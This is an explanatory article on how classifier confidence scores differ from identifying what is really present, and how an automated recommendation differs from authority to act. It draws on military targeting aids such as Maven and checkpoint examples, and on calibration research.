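# Classification confidence versus identification, and recommendation versus authority to act, in automated decision aids

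## Automated decision aids and the steps from sensor to action

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, a judgement or a proposed action for a decision. Many automated aids start from a sensor. Software takes in a camera or radar feed, labels what it finds, gives each label a confidence score and recommends what to do. The person at the screen can then make two separate mistakes. They can treat a confident label as an identification, meaning knowledge of what or who is actually there, or they can treat a recommendation as permission to act. For example, a soldier who has the right to fire on enemy trucks may be looking at a civilian van that the software has mislabelled. Even when a soldier knows exactly whose truck is coming, they may have no right to fire on it.

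### A truck at a checkpoint

In a hypothetical case, a camera monitors the road to a military checkpoint. When a vehicle appears, software draws a box around it on the duty officer's screen, labels it "military truck, 87%", and recommends stopping it by force. The officer has perhaps half a minute to decide. There are seven steps between the camera and the use of force, and each involves a different question.

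| Step | Question | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there? | An object on the road stands out from the background |
| Label | Which entry on the software's list fits best? | "Military truck", scored at 87% |
| Identify | What or who is this particular object, in the detail the decision needs? | An enemy truck, an allied one, or an army-surplus lorry that a farmer bought at auction |
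| Assess | What is it doing, and what would follow from acting or waiting? | An attack, a lost driver or failed brakes; people standing nearby |
| Recommend | Which action looks best? | "Stop by force" |
| Authorise | Has someone entitled to permit this action permitted it here? | The officer's orders, and any approval the officer must get from above |
| Act | Does the action stay within what the permission covers? | A barrier, a warning shot or aimed fire |

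The distinction between a label and an identification falls between the second and third steps. "Military truck" is a correct label for the farmer's lorry, but an officer who fires at it has still shot at a farmer. The distinction between a recommendation and authority to act falls between the fifth and sixth steps. Better software does not turn a recommendation into authority, because even a score of 100% would not change the officer's orders.

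The screen in this example also omits identification and assessment, going straight from a label to a proposal. "Stop by force" makes sense only if the truck is hostile and waiting is dangerous, so the proposal depends on two conclusions that nobody at the checkpoint has seen.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates the same questions in its own terms, dividing an attack on an unplanned target into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "find" is to detect a possible target, and to "fix" is to turn sensors on it, confirm its identity and locate it precisely enough to attack. Operators then track it, and if they lose it, they may have to fix or even find it again. In the "target" step, staff choose a means of attack, check the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the directives on when and how forces may fight), and obtain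 approval. An order goes to the weapon's operator only in the "engage" step, after a further confirmation that the target is hostile. The "assess" step covers the results of the strike, whereas assessment in the table comes before any proposal.

These steps can overlap. According to the U.S. Air Force, when an armed drone itself detects the target, finding and fixing can be almost simultaneous, and targeting and engagement may proceed without a lengthy approval process. This speed is legitimate if each question is still answered. The danger is that people will act as though all six questions have been answered when a fast system has resolved only the first two.

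### How a picture becomes a label

An image reaches a computer as a grid of numbers, one or more for the brightness of each pixel. A classifier is a program that turns those numbers into a score for every label on a fixed list. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes the simplest version. To score a label, the model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Sorting clothing photographs of 28 by 28 pixels into ten categories takes 7,840 weights and ten constants. Training adjusts these numbers, using many examples whose correct label is known, to raise the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Modern image classifiers perform many layers of calculation before this step, but many end in much the same way.

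The raw scores can be any numbers at all, including negative ones. To turn them into percentages, a function called softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the checkpoint software has just three labels on its list:

| Label | Raw score | e to that power | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 3.0 | 20.09 | 87% |
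| Civilian truck | 0.8 | 2.23 | 10% |
| Bus | −0.3 | 0.74 | 3% |

The percentages have to add up to 100% whatever the vehicle is, so a combine harvester would also come out as some mixture of military truck, civilian truck and bus, the only labels on the list. Only the differences between the raw scores affect the percentages. Subtracting five from each score gives −2.0, −4.2 and −5.3 but leaves the percentages at 87, 10 and 3. The figure on the officer's screen therefore compares "military truck" only with the other two labels. Calibration, meaning that labels scored at 87% are right 87% of the time, is a separate property that developers have to test on cases where they know the answer.

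A score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold, the cut-off that determines what happens at which score. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for developers, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the first does. Raising the threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Google warns against setting it halfway by default when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when the thing sought is rare.

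At the checkpoint, the same truck with the same score triggers an alert if the threshold is 80% but not if it is 90%. The threshold therefore reflects someone's judgment about which errors are more acceptable. That person may well be an engineer who was deciding when the display should draw a box around an object, and that decision does not authorize anyone to shoot at the object.

### Aided recognition, automatic recognition and teams

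Military engineers call the software side of this automatic target recognition, or ATR. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the usual design as a detector followed by a classifier. The detector picks out whatever looks unusual, then the classifier throws out the clutter and may assign a category to what remains. The system produces a report that gives at least the object's place in the image and on the map, the categories assigned to it and probability estimates. The chapter defines "target" as any object of military interest, so a system can recognise a target that nobody is allowed to attack.

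In the narrow sense, automatic target recognition (ATR) means that the machine locates and classifies targets without help. In aided target recognition (AiTR), a person remains in the decision loop and the machine reduces that person's workload. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, most ATR systems are really aided ones when the wider setting is considered. This seems right, because the two differ mainly in what people do with the machine's report, and much the same software could be used for either.

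A US Army project for gun sights on vehicles has been called both "automated" and "aided." In March 2019, ATLAS stood for Advanced Targeting and Lethality *Automated* System, and the Pentagon was assuring the public that humans would keep the final decision on lethal action, as DSIAC's *U.S. Army Clarifies Rules on Autonomous Armed Robots* (2019) reported. By late 2020, "Automated" had become "Aided" in Thompson (2020), *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, an Army video whose description promised crews three engagements in the time of one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons already in service can operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous.

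*C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes trials in which a small Army drone took off, flew to an area, searched it and sent back detections with no further human input. In this aided arrangement, detection was automatic and soldiers decided everything from nomination onwards. A squad leader who tried the system liked being able to choose which detection to nominate before calling for an attack. The Army had not yet fielded the system when the article was published.

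The looser term "human-machine teaming" often appears in the same documents. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, counts an AI system as a team member if it has its own role and responsibilities and if it and its teammates depend on each other's work. The system need not resemble a person; the committee prefers the comparison with working animals. The Atlantic Council (2023), a think tank, wants the term to cover decision-support software as well as robots. The National Academies committee states that a team's control structure is a separate matter and that calling a machine a teammate implies no loss of human control. It also reports an experiment in which a software crew member helped two people operate a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages with them but did not supply information before they asked for it, and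 having to ask slowed their work on targets.

### Civilian counterparts

Civilian systems follow the same steps. A car's software labels a shape ahead as a pedestrian, and the car warns the driver or brakes by itself. An airliner's collision-avoidance system follows transponder signals from nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend. Police face-recognition software compares a camera image with stored photographs and returns possible matches for an officer to check. A credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and the lender's cut-off determines whether the application is approved, refused or referred to a member of staff.

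### Military use in 2026

The most prominent military aid of this kind is Maven Smart System, the main US software platform for intelligence and targeting, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. The Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that analysts at the time spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). The Pentagon wanted software to alert them when something of interest appeared.

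*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of how people use Maven. Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. Analysts review and validate the labels. A user then selects a detection, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Maven covers almost the whole chain from sensor to action in one interface.

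Maven has spread quickly. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations around the world, use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes with the detections already marked. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, officials said at a conference covered in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). At the same event Stanley, whose office was long known as the CDAO and is now called SIO (Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026), credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, an average of about one every four minutes. The Army has been preparing an eight-hour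 course for Maven's operators (U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).

Other armed forces have comparable systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, along with Chinese experiments. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also argue that such software could do as much for supplying ammunition and planning air sorties as it has for targeting, where 20 people using Maven matched the work of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. They quote Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command as saying that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

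CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting with no loss of rigour. The numbers above can't confirm that, because targets struck, accounts opened and staff saved are all measures of volume or speed, and a strike on a wrongly labelled target still counts as a target struck. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate, and reports a strike that resembles the checkpoint case. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander, who had the authority to order an attack, did so. Two men were killed and a third, Barakat, lost his arm. He said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released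 the results of a second review. Maven was correct in detecting a vehicle, but the dispute is over who was in it.

US rules have so far concentrated on weapons. The main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, classifies weapon systems chiefly by the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, say the directive does not cover software that only makes recommendations. They think this is a mistake, because a commander who formally authorises a strike may be choosing from a list the system has already drawn up and ranked. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*).

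## What a classifier's confidence score measures

The officer at the checkpoint sees "military truck, 87%" and could interpret the number in at least four ways. It could be the result of the software's calculation (87%), the share of past labels with similar scores that were correct (70%), the probability that this vehicle is a military truck (11%), or the probability that stopping it by force is right (about 1%). The percentages in parentheses are based on plausible figures for the road.

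### The arithmetic behind the percentage

The screen shows only the output of the arithmetic, a softmax over the raw scores. For a list of K labels with raw scores z₁ to z_K, softmax gives label k the share

e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K)).

The ratio of two labels' shares is e raised to the difference between their raw scores. At the checkpoint, the raw score for "military truck" is 2.2 higher than the one for "civilian truck", so its share is about nine times as large. A combine harvester may fit all three labels badly, but if its raw score for "military truck" is higher than the other two by the same margins, that label also gets 87%.

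The percentages do respond to how far apart the raw scores lie. Here are the same three scores, halved and doubled:

| Label | Raw score | Share if halved | Share as it stands | Share if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 3.0 | 65.6% | 87.1% | 98.7% |
| Civilian truck | 0.8 | 21.8% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| Bus | −0.3 | 12.6% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

All three versions rank the labels in the same order, so they would score the same on an accuracy test. But the officer would see 66%, 87% or 99%, depending on the version. Which figure to believe depends on how often the software has been right when it reported similar scores.

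### Calibration and its error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(label is correct | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, exactly 80% of the inputs that score 80% have the right label. No real system achieves this, and no finite test could confirm it, because few cases share exactly the same score. Testers therefore group similar scores into bands and compare each band's average score with the share of its labels that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of those gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

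Suppose testers have 1,000 vehicles that the checkpoint software labelled "military truck", and know what each one really was:

| Score band | Vehicles | Average score | Labels that were right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 90% | 6 |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 percentage points, or 0.07. The 87% confidence score for the officer's truck falls in the middle band, where only 70% of the labels were right.

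Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the average calibration error depends on where testers draw the bands and that small test sets distort it. If testers merge a band that runs 10 points too high with an equally large one that runs 10 points too low, the errors cancel out and the average hides them. A score can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. Of the 1,000 labels above, 770 were right, so a program that gave each of these trucks 77% would have no calibration error, but the officer couldn't tell from the scores which trucks to doubt.

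Researchers often add two other measures for this reason. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong label and 0.01 for a right one, so a lower Brier score is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, while perfect ranking gives 1 even if every score is far too high.

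### From past accuracy to this vehicle

A calibration test describes a collection of cases, but the officer has to judge a single vehicle. Leap (2008), in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*, a US Air Force dissertation, describes this as a gap between the developer, who tests the system in bulk, and the user, who has to judge each output as it arrives, often in surroundings quite unlike the test. Leap wrote that there was no universally accepted way to decide how much confidence a classifier's output deserves.

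Part of the gap comes from the base rate, meaning how common a kind of object is among everything the system examines. A detector might catch 95% of weapons and wrongly flag 5% of other objects. If 100 of the 10,000 objects it examines are weapons, it would flag 95 weapons and 495 of the 9,900 harmless objects. Only 16% of those 590 alerts would be right, even though the detector catches 95% of weapons.

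| Weapons among 10,000 objects | Weapons flagged | Other objects flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 500 | 2% |

For any base rate b, the share of alerts that are right is 0.95b / (0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)). The detector is the same in every row. To make 95% of its alerts right when one object in 100 is a weapon, its makers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 5% to about 0.05%. At that base rate, the absence of an alert is much more informative, because only five of the 9,410 objects that the detector passes over are weapons.

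How often a label with a given confidence score is right also depends on how common the labeled object is. Suppose half the vehicles in the checkpoint software's test were military trucks, but only one in 20 vehicles on the actual road is. In the test, a "military truck" label in the middle confidence band was right 70% of the time, which is odds of 7 to 3. On the road, other vehicles outnumber military trucks 19 to 1, so the 3 is multiplied by 19. The odds become 7 to 57, and the label is right about 11% of the time. This calculation assumes that the software scores each kind of vehicle on the road just as it did in the test, an assumption that favors the software.

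Justifying force takes more than identifying a military truck. If nine in ten of the military trucks on this road belong to the officer's own side or its allies, the chance that this vehicle is an enemy truck is about 1%. The chance needed to justify force depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### When conditions change

A classifier's confidence can far exceed its accuracy when the kind of data it receives changes. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target recogniser that performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, said in 2021 that the program was accurate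 "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but that its confidence implied it was right 90% of the time. He blamed the training data.

These are rounded figures from a public remark. The angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the account does not show which change reduced the system's accuracy. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the system had scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test. Still, the explanation is plausible. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that algorithms become brittle when most of their training images come from one vantage point. Getting pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle is harder than filming more pedestrians to train driverless cars.

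Controlled measurements have since found gaps as large as Simpson's. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that reduce an image to a set of features from which a small classifier picks a label. They added five grades of artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to four collections of satellite and aerial images. On the original images, average accuracy was 84% and the calibration error of the trained encoders was below 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% at the middle grade of cloud and to 15% at the highest, which covered the whole image.

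Confidence scores stayed high even when solid cloud hid the ground. At the highest grade of cloud, calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly always because the model was overconfident. Sensor noise did more harm than cloud, and motion blur did less. Calibration on clear images barely predicted which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. Buyers of such systems would struggle to find even the clear-image results, since none of the 152 papers on satellite-image models that Lehmann and colleagues checked reported a calibration measure.

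The clouds were synthetic and the researchers trained only the small classifier on top of each encoder, so other set-ups might do better. But bad weather clearly affects military systems in service. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put the accuracy of Maven, the US targeting platform, at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and at under 30% in conditions such as poor visibility. These figures don't show whether Maven's confidence scores fell when its accuracy did, which an analyst would need to know.

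### Objects that are not on the list

In open-set conditions, which include almost any road, the system may meet kinds of object that are not among its labels. Softmax still divides 100% among the listed labels, but an even split would at least be a warning. An officer who saw "military truck 34%, civilian truck 33%, bus 33%" for a combine harvester would know to look again.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that in a very common type of network, multiplying almost any input by ever larger factors makes one label's share approach 100%. A ReLU network sets negative values to zero between its layers. This divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores are straight-line functions of the input. As the input is scaled up, it eventually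 enters a region that it never leaves. The differences between the raw scores then keep growing, with the same effect as doubling them in the table above. Rejecting low scores does not catch such inputs, because their scores are extremely high.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph's values cannot be multiplied indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the simple examples behind this worry are also misleading. On that view, deep networks filter images for features that matter to their task, and the score reflects how strongly those features appear and how familiar their combination is. A picture with nothing truck-like in it may well get a low score. This is a fair point, but it offers little reassurance at a checkpoint, because unlisted vehicles such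 as harvesters, cranes and fire engines have wheels and cabs like the trucks on the list.

As a remedy, Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their scores evenly across classes when shown noise images. This also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs and left accuracy on the original task about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a "none of these" class and proves that this class comes to dominate the others far from the training data. The guarantee applies only to inputs very far from that data, and a harvester is closer. Adding a second sensor does not help by itself if its software chooses from the same list of classes.

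### Are modern networks overconfident?

Guo and colleagues are usually cited for the claim that modern neural networks are overconfident. In 2017 they compared a small network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on the same photographs. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its average confidence exceeded that accuracy. They attributed this to training, which rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still raise those probabilities by spreading its raw scores further apart. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

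That finding describes the networks of its time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer designs were better calibrated and held up better when conditions changed. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, and found the three newer ones underconfident on familiar images. One of these, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.094 against 0.038.

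The newer models' calibration improved as Hekler and colleagues degraded the images. Worse images tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so models that start out underconfident become better calibrated before they become overconfident. But when the researchers retrained the models on pictures of skin lesions and degraded those, calibration error rose along with the number of mistakes, as it had for older networks. They suspect that the earlier robustness came from training on huge numbers of similar images rather than from the networks' design.

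Roschewitz and colleagues studied real changes, such as new scanners, different laboratory stains and other patient populations, instead of artificial ones. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. Those that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. This is compatible with Lehmann and colleagues' finding that encoders trained on satellite images became more overconfident under cloud than encoders trained on everyday photographs, because Lehmann and colleagues compared two kinds of prior training, not prior training with none.

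It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a modern network is overconfident in familiar conditions, though the assumption is much more reasonable when conditions have just got worse.

### Confidence in words

Language models and vision-language models (which also take images) can give a confidence figure in their answers, such as "military truck, 90% sure". The model generates this figure as text, so it may differ from the model's internal probabilities.

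*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that were recent in early 2026 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Choosing among four options at random and stating 25% confidence each time would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than this random baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

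ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. With both leaders at 0.103, that is a thin basis for the claim, and the Brier score partly rewards accuracy anyway. The five models below the baseline are better evidence that a model can answer reasonably well and still misstate its chances.

Confidence estimates have larger errors on harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chance on each. The researchers removed unsuitable entries, leaving 87. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%). The calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score was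 worse than if the model had estimated 50% for every conjecture.

The estimates were still useful for choosing problems. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly have started with the highest-rated problems while ignoring the exact percentages. The estimates were forecasts of success on unsolved problems, not judgments of answers already given, so the size of the error may not carry over to image labels.

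Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found the reverse pattern in Qwen2-VL, a small open model, using 100 photographs of food. On clear pictures the model was right 99% of the time and its stated confidence was about 90%, so its calibration error was low. But its stated confidence was nearly the same for every picture, and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.49). When Ferdous darkened the pictures severely, accuracy fell to 22% while stated confidence stayed at 87%, a gap of 65 points, the same as in Simpson's account.

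The probabilities that Qwen2-VL assigned to the words of its own answers were much more informative than its stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92 on clear pictures. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why the two can differ. It reports that language models carry a well-calibrated signal of their own accuracy along one direction in their internal activity, and their stated confidence along another, almost perpendicular direction. A developer with access to a model's internals may therefore be able to get a better score than the one the model writes. But in Ferdous's darkest pictures, the internal probabilities hardly fell either, and their AUROC dropped to 0.62, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. Ferdous tested only two small models on one kind of image, and the second, SmolVLM, rarely gave a usable confidence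 figure.

### Recalibration

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, in which developers divide every raw score by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit a set of examples held back from training. A temperature of 2 produces the "halved" column in the table of truck scores and turns the officer's 87% into 66%. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so accuracy stays the same.

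Temperature scaling can work very well on familiar images. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. But the method assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the examples used to choose the temperature, meaning the same mix of objects under the same conditions. Even then, the scores will be about right only on average, and the method cannot identify which labels are wrong.

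When the assumption fails, recalibration may have no effect or may increase the error. Lehmann and colleagues set the temperature on clear images, and under moderate cloud the average error of the satellite-trained encoders went from 0.400 to 0.403. On Ferdous's darkest pictures, the error rose from 0.650 to 0.756. The model's scores had been slightly too low on clear pictures, so recalibration raised them, and it also raised the scores on dark pictures, where nearly every answer was wrong. Much the same probably happened to EVA, one of the underconfident models in the study by Hekler and colleagues, whose error on the most degraded images was higher after recalibration than before.

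Roschewitz and colleagues improved calibration under changed conditions by adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration set, or by averaging several models, but such improvements often worsened calibration on familiar images. Lehmann and colleagues found a sharp trade-off with a different type of classifier, a Gaussian process, which roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

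### Abstention

A system can also decline to label a case when its score is low and pass it to a person, which Leap calls a non-declaration. If the checkpoint software labeled only trucks with scores of 90% or more, it would label 500 of the 1,000 trucks in the calibration table and be right 90% of the time instead of 77%. Someone would have to examine the other 500. Each threshold has its own accuracy and rate of non-declaration, and Leap proposed that users choose among these combinations according to what they value.

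Abstention alone does not guarantee accuracy on the remaining cases, because mistakes with high scores are still accepted. The 90% was measured on past cases, and it will hold in future only if the new cases are similar and wrong labels still tend to get lower scores. Lehmann and colleagues tested abstention by dropping the 10% of images with the lowest scores. This raised accuracy on clear images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as image quality fell, and a few encoders did slightly worse with abstention than without.

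A better filter would use something other than the score. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before classification, so that the model never labels a picture that is too dark. Leap built a separate detector for objects outside the system's library of known targets. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for unusual patterns in a network's internal features, although they have not shown that this would restore calibration.

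### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and provides a guarantee about that set. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained the method at an Army-focused workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). It works on top of any classifier. Developers first choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate label agrees with the classifier's output. At the checkpoint, this could be 100 minus the label's percentage. They then compute the score for the *true* label of each vehicle in a held-out set and find the value that 95% of these scores do not exceed.

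If that value is 92, any label with a share of at least 8% goes into the set from then on. The officer's vehicle had 87% for "military truck", 10% for "civilian truck" and 3% for "bus", so the screen would show "military truck or civilian truck". Officers would then see the alternative they need to rule out, though experiments would be needed to show whether seeing two labels makes them take more care.

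About 95% of such sets are guaranteed to contain the true label, even if the classifier's own percentages are poorly calibrated, which is the method's main attraction. But the guarantee is an average over all vehicles, so, as Roth pointed out, a group that makes up less than 5% of the cases could have no coverage at all. If 3% of the vehicles on the road are buses, the software could leave "bus" out of the set for every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Developers can set a separate threshold for each group, but a vehicle can belong to several groups, such as buses, green vehicles and vehicles travelling at night.

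The standard method also needs new cases to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so fog or a new camera angle can void the guarantee. Roth described a newer algorithm that adjusts its thresholds as examples accumulate and keeps coverage close to the target across overlapping groups, even when conditions shift. Its guarantee applies to long-run averages and relies on past examples with known answers, which a checkpoint has only if somebody finds out what each vehicle was. Neither version helps with the combine harvester, because no set drawn from "military truck", "civilian truck" and "bus" can contain the right answer.

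## What counts as identifying an object or a person

Even if the label "military truck" is correct, a duty officer at a checkpoint doesn't know whose truck it is, who is driving it or whether it would be lawful to attack it. People use "identification" for the answer to any of these questions, and official definitions have differed on which ones it covers.

### Johnson's criteria

The usual military scale began as a way of measuring night-vision equipment. In 1958 John Johnson, at a US Army laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, wanted to know how sharp an image had to be for a trained observer to perform various tasks with it. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes his method. Johnson moved a target away until an observer could barely detect it. He then put a pattern of bars at the same distance and made the bars finer until the observer could barely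 tell them apart. The number of line pairs (a dark bar and a light one) that fitted across the target's smallest dimension was the resolution needed for detection. He repeated this for orientation (seeing which way the target lay), recognition and identification, using nine targets in all.

| Line pairs needed | Detection | Orientation | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.9 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
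| M-48 tank | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Jeep | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Standing soldier | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of all nine | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

These numbers convert directly into distances. Johnson's formula for the number of line pairs across a target is

N = T₀h / R,

where T₀ is the finest pattern the sensor can resolve, h is the target's smallest dimension and R is the range. Take a camera that resolves two line pairs per milliradian (the angle that one metre fills at a distance of one kilometre) and a truck 2.4 metres high. N is then 4.8 divided by the range in kilometres. In clear air, an observer could detect the truck at 5.3 km, recognise it as a truck at about 1.1 km and identify it at 600 metres. At 60 km/h, the truck would cover those last 600 metres in 36 seconds.

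In 1974 Johnson and a colleague, Walter Lawson, extended the method to infrared sensors. They added a level called classification, such as telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, and cut the average for recognition from four line pairs to three. They also presented the figures as the resolution at which an observer has a 50% chance of success, and warned against treating them as rigid. By that measure, if a camera is said to "identify" a truck at 600 metres, observers using it will identify the truck at that distance about half the time.

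Donohue thinks the criteria made equipment much easier to test, but complains that Johnson published no raw data and described neither his observers nor the backgrounds. Johnson also never defined "recognition" or "identification", so others supplied definitions. In one widely used version, recognition means telling a house from a truck or a man, and identification means describing the target as fully as the observer's knowledge allows, such as a motel, a pickup truck or a policeman. An Air Force version is almost the same, except that its last example of identification is "an enemy tank". Johnson's experiments measured how much detail observers needed, but did not test whether they could tell which side a tank belonged to.

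### Two definitions of identification

By about 1992, allegiance had become part of the definition. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005), a report from the Army's night-vision directorate, lists the definitions that Army war games and sensor models then used and a revised set for fighting in cities and against terrorists.

| Level | About 1992 | 2005 |
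|---|---|---|
| Detection | An object of possible military interest | Something makes the observer look closer |
| Classification | Tracked or wheeled vehicle, foot soldier, helicopter, aeroplane | Much the same, plus "human or other animal" |
| Recognition | A tank or a personnel carrier | The same, plus civilian types such as bulldozers and saloon cars; for a person, headgear or something in the hands |
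| Identification | The model, such as M1A2 or T-80, *and its allegiance* | The model; for a person, signs of being armed or a possible combatant |
| Feature identification | (no such level) | The make of a car, the type of rifle, the country of a uniform, an individual face |

The 2005 report states that none of its levels, including the highest, confirms allegiance. An observer could determine the model of a tank, or the country of a soldier's uniform, without establishing which side the tank or soldier was on.

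The older definition made sense during the Cold War, when an observer who could name a tank's model also knew its side. An M1 was American or allied, and a T-80 was Soviet. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, warned that this was ending because enemies and allies might now own the same equipment. Self and colleagues had another reason to separate model from side. Their revision had to cover commercial vehicles, and a pickup of any make could belong to anybody.

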